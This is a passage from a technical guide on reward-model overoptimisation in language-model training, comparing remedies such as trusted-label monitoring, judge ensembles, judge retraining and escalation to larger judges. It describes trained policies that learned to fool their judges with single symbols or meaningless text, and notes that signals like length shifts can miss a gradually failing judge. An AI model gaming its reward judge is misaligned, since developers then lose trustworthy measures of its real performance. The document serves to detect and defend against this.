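Training a judge for the task can also backfire. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics. A program first compared each answer with the correct one. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but in the team's tests they rejected about 14% of right ones because of unfamiliar formatting. A 1.5B judge therefore rechecked every answer the program rejected. This raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the program alone.

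The team then fine-tuned the 1.5B judge on about 20,000 examples of checking answers. Among answers that the program had rejected, the judge now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. The share of answers it accepted that were correct also rose, from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained against this more accurate judge peaked at 55.6 and then collapsed. After about 450 steps, the policy had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text.

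Lyu and colleagues audited both versions of this judge. The fine-tuned version accepted two of the worthless patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. The fine-tuning examples were judgements of ordinary solutions, so they probably taught the judge nothing about worthless answers. Adding such answers to the training data, labelled as wrong, seems an obvious fix, but neither team tested it.

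Huang and colleagues recommend judges that give only a verdict, because text in an answer can steer a judge's reasoning. In a further run with a 3B version of xVerify, less than half the size of the policy, the judge's rewards never differed from trusted ones by more than 0.004. This seems to conflict with Meta's experiment, where verdict-only judges failed much sooner than judges that had copied the gold judge's written reasoning. But Meta's judges had no correct answers to compare with, so they had to work out the quality of each response themselves. Reasoning is probably worth the risk of being steered only when a judge has to do this.

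### Why the training reward gives no warning

For a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, the average reward is

$$R = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

where $a$ is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $t$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is its false-positive rate. The reward rises when the policy improves, but it also rises when the judge accepts more wrong answers. This table uses invented numbers.

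| | At the start | The policy has improved | The policy has fooled the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Average reward | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A developer who sees only the reward can't tell the last two columns apart, but a hundred trusted labels are enough to separate them. In the first, the judge accepts about 2 of 20 wrong answers, and in the second about 20 of 40.

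Huang and colleagues monitored their runs this way. At each checkpoint, the current policy answered 1,000 of the training questions, and GPT-4o marked the answers against the correct ones. They had first checked GPT-4o against two people on 1,000 examples and found close agreement (kappa of 0.93). The fine-tuned judge's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 steps on one set of mathematics problems, 400 on another and 200 on a set of general science questions. Checking throughout training is useful because the same judge can fail at very different times on different data.

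The developer needs more labels to detect a smaller change. If the judge and the trusted labels disagree on a tenth of the answers, 1,000 labels are enough to measure the gap between the two rewards to within about 2 percentage points, and 200 to within about 4. The false-positive rate is harder to measure because only wrong answers count towards it. If 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge accepts a fifth of them, the developer can measure the rate to within about 4.5 points.

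The answers used to audit the judge must come from the current policy. A frozen judge gives the same verdicts on a fixed set of old answers throughout training, so its accuracy on them stays the same even while the policy is exploiting its errors.

For mathematics, the developer can withhold the correct answers from the judge and use them only for monitoring. For writing or advice, the labels have to come from people or a stronger judge. In Meta's experiment, the stronger judge also gave bad answers high scores, so people should read some of the highest-scoring answers even when both judges rate them highly.

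Other signs of exploitation are easier to monitor. In the Gemini run, the judge's written responses became shorter as the policy learned to fool it, and their length is easy to log. This comes from a single experiment, however, and a judge that gives only a verdict writes no explanation to measure. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy's answers became shorter, and runs in which a pattern took over finished in about 2.7 hours on average, compared with 5.5 to 7 hours for the others. In other experiments, though, policies exploited their judges by writing longer answers.

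A sharp rise or fall in length is therefore a good reason to label an extra sample. So is a sudden jump in the reward, which accompanied the failure in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The absence of a jump is weak evidence that the judge is still working, because the Gemini judge got worse gradually. None of these experiments measured how early such signs appear or how often they are false alarms.

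### Several small judges instead of one

If a policy finds an answer that one judge overrates, another judge may still score it correctly. An *ensemble* uses this by having several judges score every answer. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer. They compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_5$: taking the mean $\bar{r}$, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

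$$\bar{r} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_5)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that five judges score a good answer and a bad one that exploits the first judge. The scores are invented, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Answer | The five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Bad | 3.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

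The bad answer still has the higher mean score, because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The good answer scores higher under both of the more cautious rules.

With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single judge, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were flipped. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in this setting, but averaging the judges' scores did when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty, a twentieth of what a single judge needed. They still helped when each judge had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so a developer can combine an ensemble with larger judges.

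By the earlier count, five 7B reward models add 10% to the compute of a 70B policy, compared with 2% for one 7B model and 20% for a single 70B reward model. The five take up 70 gigabytes, half as much as the 70B model. Five reasoning judges would need five times as much compute as one, which is much harder to justify. Coste and colleagues argued that an ensemble takes little compute because it needs only fine-tuning, whereas a larger reward model needs compute-intensive pretraining. That argument is weaker now that developers can download much larger open models.

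An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Five copies trained on the same data from the same base model may all favour long answers, and then even the lowest of their scores for a long answer would be too high. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

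Wolf's team also tried combining the judges from several rounds of training. With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the newest judge alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better. The team also averaged the weights of the 70-million-parameter judges into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one judge and did about as well as averaging their scores.

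### Retraining the judge on the policy's new answers

As the policy's answers drift from the judge's training data, the developer can collect new answers, have people or the teacher label them, and retrain the judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. In each round, they added labelled answer pairs for 1,000 prompts, trained a new judge, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

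In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. This held even when the judge trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs, as many as in the first round, so fresh answers help even without more data. Training on the pairs from all four rounds worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

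Starting each round from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights did better on average, but it couldn't rescue runs that had overoptimised badly. A developer should therefore keep the original checkpoint and expect to discard a policy that has learned to exploit its judge.

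The labels may be the cheapest part, since 1,000 of them cost about $2 at the price Chang and colleagues quote for GPT-5. Human labels would cost far more, but the developer needs them if the policy's answers fool the teacher too. Repeating the policy's training is the main expense, since four full rounds take four times the compute of one. If a run has already failed, however, the developer has to repeat it anyway, and retraining the small judge adds almost nothing to the cost.

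### Passing uncertain cases to a larger judge

Developers can also keep the small judge for most answers and send the rest to a larger one. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers, and with DeepSeek-R1 as the larger judge. The reward model also uses its internal representation of each pair to estimate how far the pair lies from its training data. When that distance exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1.

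Xu and colleagues send a pair of answers to a larger judge only when the pair is unlike the small judge's training data, because a more capable judge may well do better there. When the small judge is unsure because two answers are about equally good, people disagree about them too, and a larger judge has little to add.

The table shows the results on RM-Bench.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time taken |
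|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

The times are for the unfamiliar pairs, which took DeepSeek-R1 slightly longer than random ones.

Sending on even a small share of cases can dominate the cost of judging. If the small judge costs 1 unit per case, the larger one costs $R$ units, and the developer sends on a share $e$, the average cost per case is

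$$1 + eR$$

If the larger judge costs ten times as much per case as the small one, sending it 10% of cases doubles the total cost (1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2). That is still a fifth of the cost of using the larger judge for every case.

Doubling the compute used for judging matters less when judging takes little compute to begin with. In the earlier example, a 7B reasoning judge that gives eight verdicts adds 18% to the policy's compute, and a 70B one adds 180%. Sending a tenth of the answers from the 7B judge to the 70B judge raises the added compute to 36%. A 7B reward model adds only 2%. Sending a tenth of its cases to a 70B reasoning judge that gives one verdict triples the judging compute, but only to 6% of the policy's.

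The trained policies improved only modestly. Xu and colleagues trained an 8B policy on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. Its win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 28.9% when 9.0% of the pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, and 29.8% when 18.3% did. Sending similar numbers of randomly chosen pairs gave 27.7% and 28.5%. The reward model was as large as the policy, and the team compared finished policies without tracking overoptimisation, so it's unclear how well this method would protect a much smaller judge.

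The method also depends on the small judge being uncertain when it is wrong. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time. Sending 10.7% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this only to 49.2%, no better than guessing. The reward model's uncertainty evidently failed to flag many of the remaining errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies this as a general problem. A judge that is weaker and cheaper to run than the system it oversees has to detect when it needs help, but language models often estimate their own uncertainty poorly.

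Lail and Markham found that a simpler signal, variation among repeated scores, worked badly. They had GPT-5.4 mini score each answer eight times and used the larger GPT-5.4 more when the scores varied. The variation identified errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. One version of the method reached 74.9% accuracy and cost more than averaging the eight GPT-5.4 mini scores, which reached 79.2%. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for that type of question raised the smaller judge's accuracy to 81.5% at almost no extra cost.

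In reinforcement learning, sending only some of a GRPO group's answers to the larger judge can also distort training. Suppose the larger judge scores every answer a point lower than the small one does. If only one answer in the group goes to the larger judge, the policy learns to avoid that answer even if it is as good as the others. The developer should send the whole group to the larger judge or, like Xu and colleagues, combine verdicts on pairs.

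### Choosing between a larger judge and the other remedies

These experiments did not compare all the remedies on the same policy, so the following order reflects the resources each one requires and results from separate experiments.

1. Give the judge correct answers to compare with wherever they exist. A small judge trained for this comparison may then be enough, as xVerify was.
2. Have people label about 200 of the policy's own answers, and compare both the small judge and its teacher with those labels. If most of the errors are the teacher's, get better labels first, because a larger judge trained by the same teacher will probably repeat them.
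3. Audit the judge with worthless answers to the hardest prompts, and measure how often the policy writes such answers. If any pattern would earn more than about one reward per step, add examples of it to the judge's training data as wrong answers, then repeat the audit.
4. Make the cheap improvements. For a reasoning judge, state the criteria in the prompt and average about three scores. For a reward model, try a larger one now if memory allows, since going from 7B to 70B adds only 18% to a 70B policy's compute.
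5. Train the policy, and label a fresh sample of its answers at each checkpoint. If the trusted score rises along with the reward, the judge is good enough so far. Early stopping, a KL penalty or a critic may delay trouble, but none of them repairs the judge.
6. If the two scores separate, stop and collect a few hundred wrong answers that the judge accepted. Score them again with several copies of the small judge, trained from different random seeds, and with a larger judge.

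The results of the last step suggest which remedy to use. The compute figures are shares of the policy's compute, for a 7B reward model and a 70B policy. The larger judge is a 70B reasoning judge that gives one verdict per answer.

| Result on the wrong answers | Remedy | Added judging cost |
|---|---|---|
| The small copies disagree | An ensemble of five, with a penalty for disagreement | 8% |
| The small copies all accept them, but with high uncertainty, and the larger judge rejects them | Pass uncertain cases to the larger judge | 4% for a tenth of the cases |
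| The small copies all accept them with confidence, and the larger judge rejects them | Retrain the small judge on these answers, using the larger judge's labels | Almost none |
| A retrained small judge fails again, and the larger judge still rejects them | Use the larger judge for every answer | 38% |
| The larger judge accepts them too | Collect correct answers or human labels | Depends on the labels |

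After any of these changes, the developer should restart from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning and repeat the audit. A larger judge needs the same monitoring as a small one.
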